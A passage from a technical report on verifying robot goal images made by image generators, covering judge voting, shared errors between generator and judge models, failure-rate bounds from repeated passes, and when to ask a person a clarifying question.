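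Subasic and colleagues took a vote across the five wordings, accepting a grade only when more than half agreed. The accepted grades had correlations with human grades of 0.55 to 0.63 on three datasets, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a plain average. But 41% of the cases graded on a scale had no majority and so received no grade. When the researchers filled those gaps with the average, the result beat the plain average on only one of the three datasets. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from setting contested cases aside. In a goal check, those cases count as uncertain and go to a person.

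### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two judges each accept 10% of wrong pictures, 1% of wrong pictures will get past both when their errors are independent, but up to 10% will when their errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they had the same developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. In the most extreme case, two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. Similar training data, overly literal reading, or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, but the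 study could not separate these causes.

Consistency checks can't find a mistake that every model shares. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that such errors leave no contradiction to detect if they are internally consistent. If the image generator and the judge were both trained on captions that often call a glass a cup, the generator may draw a glass for "cup" and the judge may approve it. Writing "the mug with the handle" in the checklist instead of "cup" removes that risk.

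Direct measurements of the errors that image generators share with their judges are hard to find. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, uses a method that would also work for wrong pictures from several generators. It gives judges only answers known to be wrong, hides which model produced each one, and tests whether a judge accepts its own errors more readily than those of other models. The analysis accounts for some judges being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing. Until such tests are done, a quick look at the picture by the person is probably the most independent check available.

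### How many passes are enough?

If a person has inspected the single picture that the robot will pursue, the generator's failure rate hardly matters. It matters a great deal when a person approves a description for repeated use, because the system will keep generating goals that nobody inspects, as SuSIE does throughout a task.

Suppose 20 independent candidates all pass. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

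p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Twenty passes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%. One failure among the 20 raises that limit to 21.6%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Independent passes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because a task with 20 generated subgoals would then include at least one wrong subgoal about 18% of the time. At a 13.9% failure rate, this would happen 95% of the time.

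The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but pictures generated from the same wording are not. Suppose one wording in ten always fails and the rest always succeed. A test with five randomly chosen wordings and four seeds each produces 20 pictures, and all of them will pass 59% of the time. With 20 different wordings, all the pictures would pass only 12% of the time. If the seed made no difference, the first test would amount to five trials, and five passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

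Zhu and colleagues handle this by treating each intended scene as one unit in their statistics, however many wordings and frames it has. Someone testing a single description should likewise count wordings rather than pictures to estimate how often a new wording will fail. Photographs raise the same problem, because 299 pictures of one tidy counter provide little evidence about a cluttered one.

The judge's errors weaken the bound further. If the judge misses half of all failures, 20 passes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

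### When to ask the person

Variation between candidates may mean that the request is ambiguous or that the generator is unreliable. One way to tell is to generate again from a sentence with only one reading, such as "put the mug with the handle on the shelf". If the glass no longer appears, the original word was ambiguous, and asking the person what they meant would help unless the checklist has already settled it. If the glass still appears, the generator is unreliable, and asking the person won't fix it.

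Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it is expected to bring. Let U(y) be how good outcome y is for the person, h the conversation so far, a the question and o the answer. Then

V(a | h) = E_o [ max_y E[ U(y) | h, a, o ] ] − max_y E[ U(y) | h ]

The formula subtracts the expected value of choosing now from the expected value of choosing after the person answers. Suppose the system thinks there is a 70% chance that the person means the mug and a 30% chance that they mean the glass, and that the right object is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Choosing the mug now is worth 0.7. Choosing after a reliable answer is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.3. Asking which end of the shelf to use is worth nothing if the person doesn't care, even if the generated pictures differ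 on this. The system should ask only if the question's value exceeds the burden of the interruption, measured in the same units.

Unreliable answers quickly reduce the value of asking. If the person answers correctly only 90% of the time, perhaps because the question is confusing, asking is worth 0.2. At 70% it is worth nothing, because even the answer "glass" would leave the two objects equally likely. This supports the approach in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026). The robot looks for the visual attribute, such as colour or shape, that best separates the possible objects, but also considers how easily people can answer.

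A simpler rule is to ask when uncertainty is high. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when the entropy of its beliefs about the person's goal exceeds a threshold. The threshold jumps after each question and then falls, so that the robot doesn't keep interrupting. But entropy doesn't measure how much a wrong guess would matter. A 50/50 split between the ends of the shelf has an entropy of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.61 for the 70/30 split between mug and glass, so a system that counts the two ends as different goals would be quicker to ask the useless question about the shelf.

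The question can be short. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a model scores each possible outcome against the instruction, and if several remain plausible, the robot asks one question that lists them. In the kitchen, the robot would ask, "Should I put the mug or the glass on the shelf?" Showing the two candidate pictures would also work and avoid the disputed word.

A fixed rule in the surrounding software is safer than leaving the decision to a general-purpose model, because such models rarely ask for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models that had to place pieces according to a helper's instructions. In the version with images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. All three asked more often when their beliefs were more spread out, but the signal was too weak to trigger questions reliably.

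Training can improve the questions. Pranav M R and colleagues split detailed image descriptions into separate facts, hid some of them, and rewarded a small language model, Qwen3-8B, for recovering the hidden facts from a simulated user. When allowed one question per hidden fact, the trained model recovered 78% of them, up from 28% before training. It recovered about 14% when allowed no questions, so the improvement came from asking rather than guessing.

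Seventy-six people then tried to reproduce photographs by describing them to the model and answering its questions for as long as they liked.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Total time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

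The trained model's questions and the answers to them were longer, at about 95 words per exchange compared with 40, but the rounds were still shorter and the images closer to the photographs. The gains in similarity are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the study doesn't show whether people were more satisfied. It also compares good questions with poor ones, so it doesn't measure the burden a question adds compared with not asking.

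The participants could look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer, but someone who wants the mug put away may have no preference about which end of the shelf it goes on until the robot asks.
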